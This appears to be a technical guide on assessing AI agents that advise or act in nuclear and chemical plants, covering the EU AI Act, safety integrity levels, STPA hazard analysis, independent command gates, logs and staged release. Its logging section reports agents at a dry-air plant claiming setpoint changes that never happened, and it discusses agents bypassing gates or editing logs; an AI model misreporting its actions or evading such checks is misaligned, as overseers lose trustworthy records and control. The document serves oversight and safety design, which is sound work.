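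In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) considers how to analyse the safety of human-AI teams. Bye notes that a session at the NRC's March 2026 conference proposed that AI would "redefine operational boundaries", and asks whether the same questions apply to every boundary. They probably don't, because the risks differ from one rung of the ladder to the next.

### When the EU calls a system high-risk

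The high-risk uses of AI listed in the EU's AI Act include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A component counts as a safety component if it performs a safety function, or if its failure would endanger people or property.

An agent that detects a dangerous loss of cooling at a power station could therefore be high-risk even if it only sounds an alert, while a tool that finds old maintenance reports normally would not be. The list doesn't include chemical production, so the same agent at a chemical plant might fall outside this category. However, AI built into certain regulated products can be high-risk under a separate rule.

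These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally subject to the duties only if its design later changes significantly. A plant that installs an agent in early 2027 and replaces its language model in 2028 may have to work out whether the replacement is a significant design change.

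The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, ensure it keeps logs, and show that it is suitably accurate and secure. People must be able to override or stop it, and the design must help them stay aware of automation bias. The plant must assign oversight to trained people with the authority to intervene. The Act sets no minimum for how often those people must catch wrong advice, so a supplier could provide a stop button and a warning without knowing whether crews use either in time.

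### Safety functions in process plants

Chemical plants and refineries generally follow IEC 61511, which adapts the broader standard IEC 61508 to the process industries. Both standards cover safety functions, such as closing a valve when a vessel gets too hot. Engineers identify the hazard, decide how much each protective layer must reduce the risk, and then show that the equipment is reliable enough.

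Suppose a vessel would overheat once every five years, and the company will tolerate a rupture once in 10,000 years. Protection must reduce the frequency by a factor of:

10,000 / 5 = 2,000

If one safety function has to provide all of that, it may fail at most once in 2,000 demands. This puts it in safety integrity level (SIL) 3, which covers failure probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. SIL 4 is stricter, and few process plants use it.

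The company might hope that an agent would catch some cases of overheating before the safety function has to act. IEC 61511 normally lets a company credit an ordinary control layer with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. If the agent received that full credit, the safety function could fail as often as once in 200 demands, which requires only SIL 2 and is usually cheaper to build. But the agent would have to be independent of both the safety function and whatever caused the overheating, so the company could claim no credit for it if the agent itself had raised the temperature setting.

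The amount of evidence needed also differs. To show with 95% confidence that an agent misses no more than one case in ten, engineers would need 29 successes in a row on independent, realistic tests. To show that it misses no more than one in 2,000, they would need about 6,000. With conventional safety equipment, engineers can rely partly on known failure rates for its parts and on logic simple enough to inspect, but a language model has no equivalent of either.

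The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, but engineers may depart from this recommendation if they justify doing so. In practice, the standards are least restrictive for an agent that works outside the safety functions and cannot interfere with them.

In 2024, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI. It separates AI that existing safety standards can handle, AI that needs extra measures, and AI for which no known measures are sufficient. It also accounts for how the plant uses the AI, since a model that helps engineers write software raises different concerns from one that closes a valve. The report contains guidance and no requirements. The two bodies have been developing ISO/IEC TS 22440 to turn this work into criteria that engineers can use to assess a system.

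### Who answers for the agent's advice

Existing law partly settles who is responsible for an accident. The owner of an American nuclear plant remains responsible for its safe operation, and the NRC can take action against an individual operator's licence. The main international nuclear liability conventions make the company that runs the plant pay for harm to the public, even if a supplier's product caused the accident. American law reaches a similar result through insurance. In other industries, EU product liability rules that apply from 9 December 2026 will treat software as a product, so an injured person may be able to claim against the AI's supplier.

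None of this determines how to judge the operator. Suppose the agent in the made-up plant mistakes the failure of pump B for a leak, and the operator follows its advice. The operator had the final decision, but the owner chose the agent, trained the crew to use it and perhaps praised them for responding quickly. An investigator could blame the operator for not checking the advice, or decide that the owner had provided no realistic way to do so.

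Refusing advice carries a different risk. If an operator rejects a correct recommendation, the log will contain a time-stamped warning that the operator overruled. After the event, the refusal will look worse than it did at the time, when the operator may have had good reasons to distrust the agent. Operators who expect this may start approving advice they doubt, because following the agent is easier to defend.

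The plant's own procedures could make this worse. American nuclear plants must have written procedures for important tasks, and they expect crews to follow them. If a procedure requires the operator to carry out the agent's recommendation, refusing is a violation. If the procedure makes the recommendation optional, the owner can blame the operator for either following or rejecting it.

In an emergency, 10 CFR 50.54 lets a plant depart from its licence conditions when it must act immediately to protect the public and no permitted action is clearly adequate. At an operating reactor, at least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand. An agent can suggest a departure but can't approve it, and the regulation doesn't specify how much weight the senior operator should give the suggestion.

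## What should engineers check before allowing live interventions?

The first decision is whether the plant needs an agent. CISA tells plant owners to consider whether an established technology would meet the need, and guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate suggests that dropping a low-value task may be less risky than giving it to an agent. In the made-up plant, making the two pumps' screens look different might prevent the night-shift mistake more cheaply than an agent.

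If an agent still seems worthwhile, engineers should approve one intervention at a time, on one rung of the ladder. Approval to recommend restarting pump B does not allow the agent to start the pump itself or to recommend closing a valve.

The nine checks below are in roughly the order engineers can do them. Published guidance mostly covers what to test, and owners have to set the pass marks themselves, so the last column shows what is sourced and what is inferred. Engineers should adjust the inferred numbers to their plant's risks. International criteria may follow, but Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which will contain worked examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

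| Check | Evidence to demand | Pass if | Stop if | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rung and hazards | A list of the ways the intervention could do harm if it is wrong, late or missing | Every entry has a safeguard that engineers have tested | Acting and not acting are both dangerous in some plant state, and nobody has decided which to prefer | Published method (STPA); pass mark is inference |
| 2. Plant configuration | A walk through the plant to compare it with the agent's records | Everything the intervention depends on matches, and under 1% of other entries are wrong | Equipment that the intervention depends on doesn't match and nobody can explain why | Inference |
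| 3. Calibration | Predictions for crews and conditions that the developers kept out of training | Failures occur about as often as predicted, and the estimate beats a fixed guess | The accuracy disappears with new crews | CISA on false alerts; the rest is inference |
| 4. Independent gate | Harmful and necessary commands sent straight to the gate, without the AI model | The gate refuses every harmful one and passes every necessary one | The model can change the gate's rules | Vyas and colleagues on an external gate; the test is inference |
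| 5. Response time | The slowest response of the whole chain, under load | At least a fifth of the available time is left over | The worst case exceeds the time available | CISA on testing delays; the margin is inference |
| 6. Messages | Messages per shift, and what operators did after each | Alarms and messages total at most 72 in 12 hours, and half the messages are useful | Operators mute the agent or approve without reading | EEMUA 191 for the rate; the rest is inference |
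| 7. Lost data or agent | Trials with frozen data, a cut connection and an agent that stops halfway | The plant stays safe and the crew finishes the job | Operators can't distinguish a crash from a quiet plant | CISA on fallback; the trials are inference |
| 8. Logs | A test event that an outsider reconstructs from the logs | The outsider can account for every proposal, refusal and change | The agent can edit the logs, or an action is missing | Vyas and colleagues on logging; the test is inference |
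| 9. Changes | A replay of recorded faults after each change | No safety-critical case gets worse | The supplier can change the model without notice | Vyas and colleagues on models; prompts and memory are inference |

### Hazards of a single piece of advice

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding dangerous commands, including those that can occur when no equipment has failed. The nuclear industry has evaluated and used it since about 2011, according to an NRC-sponsored study. An analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them, then diagrams who commands what and the feedback they receive. The analyst then asks how each command could be unsafe and why someone might give it anyway.

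For example, an agent might advise closing the main steam isolation valve, which shuts the pipe that carries steam away from a pressurised-water reactor's steam generators. If a tube inside a steam generator ruptures, radioactive coolant leaks into the steam, and closing the valve helps to contain it. But closing it also reduces the heat leaving the reactor, so some other form of cooling has to be working.

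VTT, Finland's technical research centre, published an analysis of an operator's command to close this valve. It considers four facts: whether a tube has ruptured, whether the feedwater pipe leaks, whether the steam pipe leaks, and whether the other cooling is adequate. They can combine in 16 ways:

| Rupture or leak? | Other cooling adequate? | Combinations | Closing the valve | Leaving it open |
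|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 1 | Shuts down the reactor needlessly | Safe |
| No | No | 1 | Removes cooling the reactor needs | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | 7 | Safe if the timing is right | Hazardous |
| Yes | No | 7 | Hazardous | Hazardous |

In seven of the 16 combinations, closing the valve and leaving it open are both hazardous. VTT's analysis resolves most of these with two rules: close the valve if a pipe leaks, but leave it open if a tube has ruptured. In three combinations, a pipe leaks and a tube has ruptured, so the rules, read literally, contradict each other. Engineers need to settle such cases before the agent goes live, or a language model will have to choose during an emergency.

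Advice adds a step to the analysis because the operator may refuse it, delay acting on it or carry it out wrongly. STPA can handle this because, as Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) explains, its diagram of who commands whom does not imply that commands will be obeyed. The handbook lists four ways a command can be unsafe, and the table applies them to the agent's advice. The first three examples adapt hazards and causes from the Finnish analysis, while the last example and all the constraints are inferences.

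| How the advice is unsafe | Example | Constraint on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give it | A tube ruptures, but a simultaneous feedwater fault keeps the water level steady, so the agent misses it | Show which faults it cannot rule out |
| The agent gives it when it would do harm | The other cooling is out for maintenance, but the agent's records list it as available | Confirm the cooling from current readings first |
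| The timing is wrong | The operator closes the valve while steam pressure is still high, and a relief valve opens | Show the pressure condition beside the advice |
| It stays up too long or disappears too soon | The other cooling fails, but the screen still shows "close valve" | Withdraw the advice when a condition changes, and tell the operator |

VTT's analysis marks the fourth kind as not applicable because the command to close the valve is a single act. An agent's advice, however, lasts as long as it is on the screen, so giving the job to an agent creates a hazard that the original command did not have.

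Correct advice can also go wrong after the operator accepts it. The operator might close the valve on the wrong steam generator, or the control equipment might show the valve as closed when it is open. In the Finnish example, the valve's sensor measures torque, not the flow of steam. The agent should therefore check steam flow or pressure before it treats the job as done.

Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep a dangerous command on the list even if a safeguard should stop it. An engineer therefore has to keep "harmful advice" on the list even if an operator must approve it. This is sensible because people often accept wrong advice. A full analysis will be longer than this table. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies the method to advanced AI, found several unsafe versions of every command it examined.

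*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the best evidence for STPA in process plants, a comparison at a fertiliser plant. An expert team used HAZOP, the industry's usual method, which looks for deviations such as "no flow". The team produced 436 actions but missed that a valve supplying seal gas had to close when part of the plant tripped, and this omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, which knew nothing about the fire, used STPA and found the problem with less than half the people and time.

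That result comes from one plant, and Leveson, who co-wrote the handbook, acknowledges that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning. VTT cites a less striking result from the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada, where STPA found more hazards than an older analysis but none that was particularly significant.

STPA also gives no probabilities. An NRC document describes a Nuclear Energy Institute process for digital equipment that fills this gap. The process uses the plant's PRA to set a target for reducing risk, and analysts then score the safeguards against that target.

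### Testing the agent's picture of the plant and crew

For the second check, inspectors have to walk through the plant and compare it with a printout of the agent's record of the plant's current state. If they pick 300 entries at random and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all entries are wrong. But a random sample could easily miss the one entry that matters, such as pump A's, so they should also check every entry that the intervention depends on. They should do the walk-through during maintenance, because the test is easiest to pass when everything is in service.

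The third check is whether the agent is calibrated, meaning that crews fail about 10% of the time when it predicts a 10% chance of failure. If crews whose data the developers never used make 300 independent attempts, each with a predicted 10% chance of failure, about 30 should fail. Anything from 20 to 40 failures would be consistent with the prediction.

Small probabilities are much harder to check. If the agent predicts a human error probability (HEP) of 1%, 300 attempts should produce about three failures, and anything from none to six would be unsurprising. A true rate of 2% would also give six or fewer failures more often than not, so the test would usually miss a twofold error in the HEP. The agent should therefore sort situations into broad HEP bands, and small differences in HEP should not change what it may do.

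For alerts about operator state, CISA recommends comparing false positives with how often the condition occurs. If the estimates of operator state are unreliable for new crews, the agent can still be useful if it follows a fixed rule, such as always asking for approval, regardless of how tired the operator seems.

### Testing the gate and the clock

Engineers can test a gate without the AI model by sending commands directly to the gate. This shows whether the gate works even when the model sends bad commands. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) treats non-AI safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment as a separate topic, and a gate used to protect equipment from bad commands fits that description.

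Park, McComb and colleagues (2026), in *A Traceable AI-Agent Operation Framework Using Graph-Based Procedures*, ran a small test of this kind on a nuclear simulator. Their gate accepted two valid actions and blocked four deliberately bad ones. One would have set a feedwater valve to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another would have shut down the reactor, and the gate blocked it because the current procedure step did not call for a shutdown.

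That second refusal is a good reason to test necessary commands as well as harmful ones. Shutting down the reactor is often the safe choice, and on a real plant, a shutdown by the operators or the automatic protection must never have to pass through the gate. Park and colleagues also defer a full check of whether an action suits the purpose of the procedure step, so a harmful valve setting between 0 and 1 could still pass.

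When the gate refuses a proposal, the agent may try again. Vyas and colleagues recommend that the gate name the limit and the size of the breach, which helps the agent correct itself, and that a conventional fallback take over after a fixed number of attempts. The number of attempts depends on the time available. In the made-up plant, the coolant overheats ten minutes (600 seconds) after pump B stops. Suppose the worst-case times are:

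- Data reaches the agent: 10 seconds
- Each attempt: 150 seconds for the agent and 30 for the gate
- The operator reads the advice and decides: 60 seconds
- The operator restarts the pump: 60 seconds

One attempt takes 310 seconds in total, two take 490 and three take 670. Three attempts would exceed the available time. Two would fit, but they would exceed the inferred limit of 480 seconds, which keeps a fifth of the available time in reserve. The plant should therefore allow one attempt and then rely on the ordinary alarm and procedure.

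Advice that passes this check may still not be useful. Even with only one attempt, it would appear 190 seconds after the pump stopped, too late to help the operator on the original night.

A remote model can add further delay. Vyas and colleagues consider cloud-hosted models acceptable for slow decisions with tens of seconds to spare, but not for tightly regulated continuous control. Engineers should measure the delay when the network is busy and many alarms are arriving.

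### Messages, silence and breakdowns

CISA's guidance includes a fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. It requires false alarms to be rare and to come with context, but gives no figure. The table's limit of 72 messages is the EEMUA 191 alarm rate for a 12-hour shift, and it covers both the agent's messages and the plant's own alarms.

Engineers need to measure usefulness separately. After a shift, operators can mark which messages changed what they did or correctly confirmed something they doubted. The overload detector from the earlier example would fail this test because only 15% of its alerts were right.

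For the seventh check, instructors can freeze the agent's data in a simulator without telling the crew and time how long the crew takes to notice. If old data could produce dangerous advice within two minutes and crews need five to spot the problem, the display fails the check. In another trial, instructors should stop the agent halfway through a sequence. CISA also wants plants to expand their existing safety and incident procedures to cover the new ways the AI can fail and how to bypass or replace it.

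### A log that doesn't depend on the agent

The agents on the South Korean dry-air plant reported setpoint changes that had never happened, so a useful log must come from the gate and the plant. Park and colleagues' main product is such a log, which records accepted and refused actions, each with its procedure step, the gate's decision and the state of the simulator beforehand. The log also includes the agent's explanation, but the researchers treat it as background because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

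Suppose that on the night shift the agent had proposed starting pump A. The entry might be:

| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time and procedure step | 04:02:40, low flow, step 3 | Gate |
| Proposed action | Start pump A | Gate |
| Decision | Refused: pump A is tagged out | Gate |
| Plant before | No flow from either pump | Plant's data recorder |
| Plant after | Pump B running at 04:04 | Plant's data recorder |
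| Operator's response | Restarted pump B by hand | Control-system log |
| Versions | Model, prompt and saved memory | Software that runs the agent |
| Agent's explanation | "Work order lists pump A as available" | Agent; not proof of anything |

The version field extends a recommendation from Vyas and colleagues to log the model's identifier with every decision. The operator's response and the "plant after" entry for refused actions are inferred additions. Park and colleagues record the plant's later state only for actions that the gate accepts, but without that entry for refused actions, a reviewer could not tell whether a refusal prevented harm or blocked something the plant needed.

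The prototype shows that this kind of log is feasible. It used a procedure map with 99 nodes and allowed 25 kinds of action, but the researchers did not measure how well the agent performed or how delays and simultaneous events affect the log. A plant should test its own log by asking someone who was not present to use it to describe what happened. In that test, the agent should report at least one false action, so that the reviewer has an error to find.

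### Changes to the model, prompt or memory

Vyas and colleagues recommend keeping the model version fixed and replaying a set of recorded faults whenever it changes. They would judge the new version by whether the gate accepts its proposals, because two differently worded answers can lead to the same action. That is a good first test, but a gate can accept an action that is within its limits and still harmful, so engineers should also compare what happens to the simulated plant.

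A change to the prompt needs the same test. A single clarifying instruction corrected Rosenthal's distillation agent, and a careless edit could presumably introduce an error. Memory is harder to control because it changes while the agent works. Engineers can approve a saved copy of the memory, keep new entries separate, and allow the agent to use a new entry without review only if it is a short-lived fact about the current shift.

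*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI tools that themselves perform safety analysis. The hazards it found include an unlogged model call, governing instructions that changed between runs, and a report that went out with unresolved errors. It ties each rule for preventing these hazards to the specific point in the software that enforces it. A plant could do the same by having the software block startup if the model, prompt or approved memory differs from the version that passed.

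### Releasing the agent in stages

CISA recommends testing first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then on the live plant. The Australian guidance favours starting with lower-risk tasks, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. The five stages below combine these ideas, but the conditions for moving from one stage to the next are inferences.

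| Stage | What it can show | What it misses | Move on when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past events | Whether the agent finds known faults from the data available at the time | How the plant would respond to the agent | It makes no harmful proposal, even when engineers alter the events |
| Shadow mode | False alerts, data faults and delays on the real plant | Most emergencies, and the crew's reactions | It passes checks 2, 5 and 6 over a period that includes maintenance |
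| Simulator trials with and without the agent | Whether crews do better, and whether they reject wrong advice | Anything the simulator gets wrong | Crews do better overall, and harm from wrong advice stays below a limit chosen beforehand |
| Advice on low-consequence tasks | How operators use the agent over months | Behaviour in emergencies | Reviewers find that operators still question the advice |
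| Action within limits | Performance when nobody approves each step | Rare failures | Each wider limit goes through the earlier stages first |

Shadow mode can come before the simulator trials because it requires only a one-way copy of the plant's data. In the trials, researchers should randomly choose which runs include the agent, and in some of those runs the agent should give wrong advice or stop working. An agent meant only to advise can stay at the fourth stage permanently.

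### Why shadow mode is not enough

Suppose the agent makes no harmful proposal in 3,000 independent cases. If the true rate of harmful proposals is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

At 200 proposals a month, collecting this evidence takes 15 months. A rate of 0.1% would still mean a harmful proposal about every five months. One harmful proposal among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

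The cases also have to be independent. Replaying 60 events 50 times each gives 3,000 results but not much more evidence than 60 cases. Sixty cases without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 5%.

Emergencies are also rare in ordinary operation. If one case in 1,000 is an emergency, 3,000 cases will include about three. Even if the agent proposes nothing harmful in those three, its rate of harmful proposals in emergencies could still be as high as 63%. The overall figure of 0.1% would come almost entirely from routine cases, but the agent is meant to help in emergencies. Engineers need to simulate emergencies with many combinations of faults and equipment out of service, and report those results separately.

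Shadow mode can't show how crews respond either, because they never see the advice. An agent might correctly report that pump B has stopped, yet its message could distract the operator from a more urgent alarm. The agent might also make a mistake that any operator would spot.

In shadow mode, the plant does not respond to the agent, so errors that build up over several actions stay hidden. Shadow mode would have hidden the drifting targets of Rosenthal's agent, for example, because the conventional controller would have kept returning the column to normal operation before each new proposal.

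Counting the agent's harmful proposals requires judgement, because when the crew successfully takes a different action, nobody sees what the agent's choice would have done. Reviewers can try both actions in a simulator, but they should decide what counts as harmful before they know which one the agent proposed.

### Reviewing events and withdrawing permission

Once the agent is live, engineers should also use post-event analysis to check whether it should keep its permission to intervene. Reviewers should examine every intervention that changed the plant and every near miss, including those in which the agent did nothing. They also need a random sample of refused proposals and quiet periods, because nobody reports it when a gate wrongly blocks a useful action and the crew manages without it.

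Reviewers can compare predicted errors with observed ones. Suppose the agent estimated an average human error probability of 2% for 400 tasks, which predicts eight errors, and the records show 17. If the estimates were right, 17 or more errors would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the estimates are probably too low. Finding only two errors would be harder to interpret, because the agent's warnings might have prevented the others.

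The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows why a review should also cover the assumptions behind the original approval. The plant was restarting after maintenance, and staff were warming the reactors with ethylbenzene, a liquid that earlier tests had shown did not react with the catalyst. As Leveson recounts, the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody repeated the tests. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst, the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and a reactor exploded. Similar reactions had already caused incidents at other Shell sites.

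Leveson proposes writing down the assumptions in a hazard analysis and watching for signs that they no longer hold. For the valve advice, the assumptions might include that the other cooling can start within five minutes, that the steam-pressure sensors are independent, and that crews have practised without the agent in the past six months. If any of these stops being true, the agent's permission should lapse even if it has made no mistakes.

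The following rules for withdrawing permission are inference, but they apply CISA's advice to set the limits in advance:

- Return the agent to recording only if it bypasses the gate, reports an action that never happened, or acts without leaving a log entry.
- Suspend advice that depends on a configuration record when that record proves wrong, until someone has checked the related records.
- Suspend an intervention whenever the plant is in a configuration outside the tested range.
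- Investigate every harmful proposal, even if the gate or an operator stopped it, and withdraw permission after two in a month.

The last threshold follows from the earlier figures. If the true rate is 0.1%, an agent that makes 200 proposals a month has an 18% chance of making at least one harmful proposal that month, but less than a 2% chance of making two or more. One harmful proposal in a month is therefore compatible with the rate the plant accepted, while two suggest that the agent has become worse or that the original tests were too easy. A single proposal that could have caused a serious accident should be enough to meet the threshold.

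The shift supervisor should be able to switch the agent off at any time without having to justify it first. Restoring permission should take longer and involve people who are not responsible for the agent's success. They would need to find the cause, correct it and repeat every check that the correction affects. Plants also have to plan for withdrawing permission during an emergency. If the agent is giving bad advice, the supervisor can hide its recommendations but keep its display of plant readings, as long as those readings come directly from the plant.
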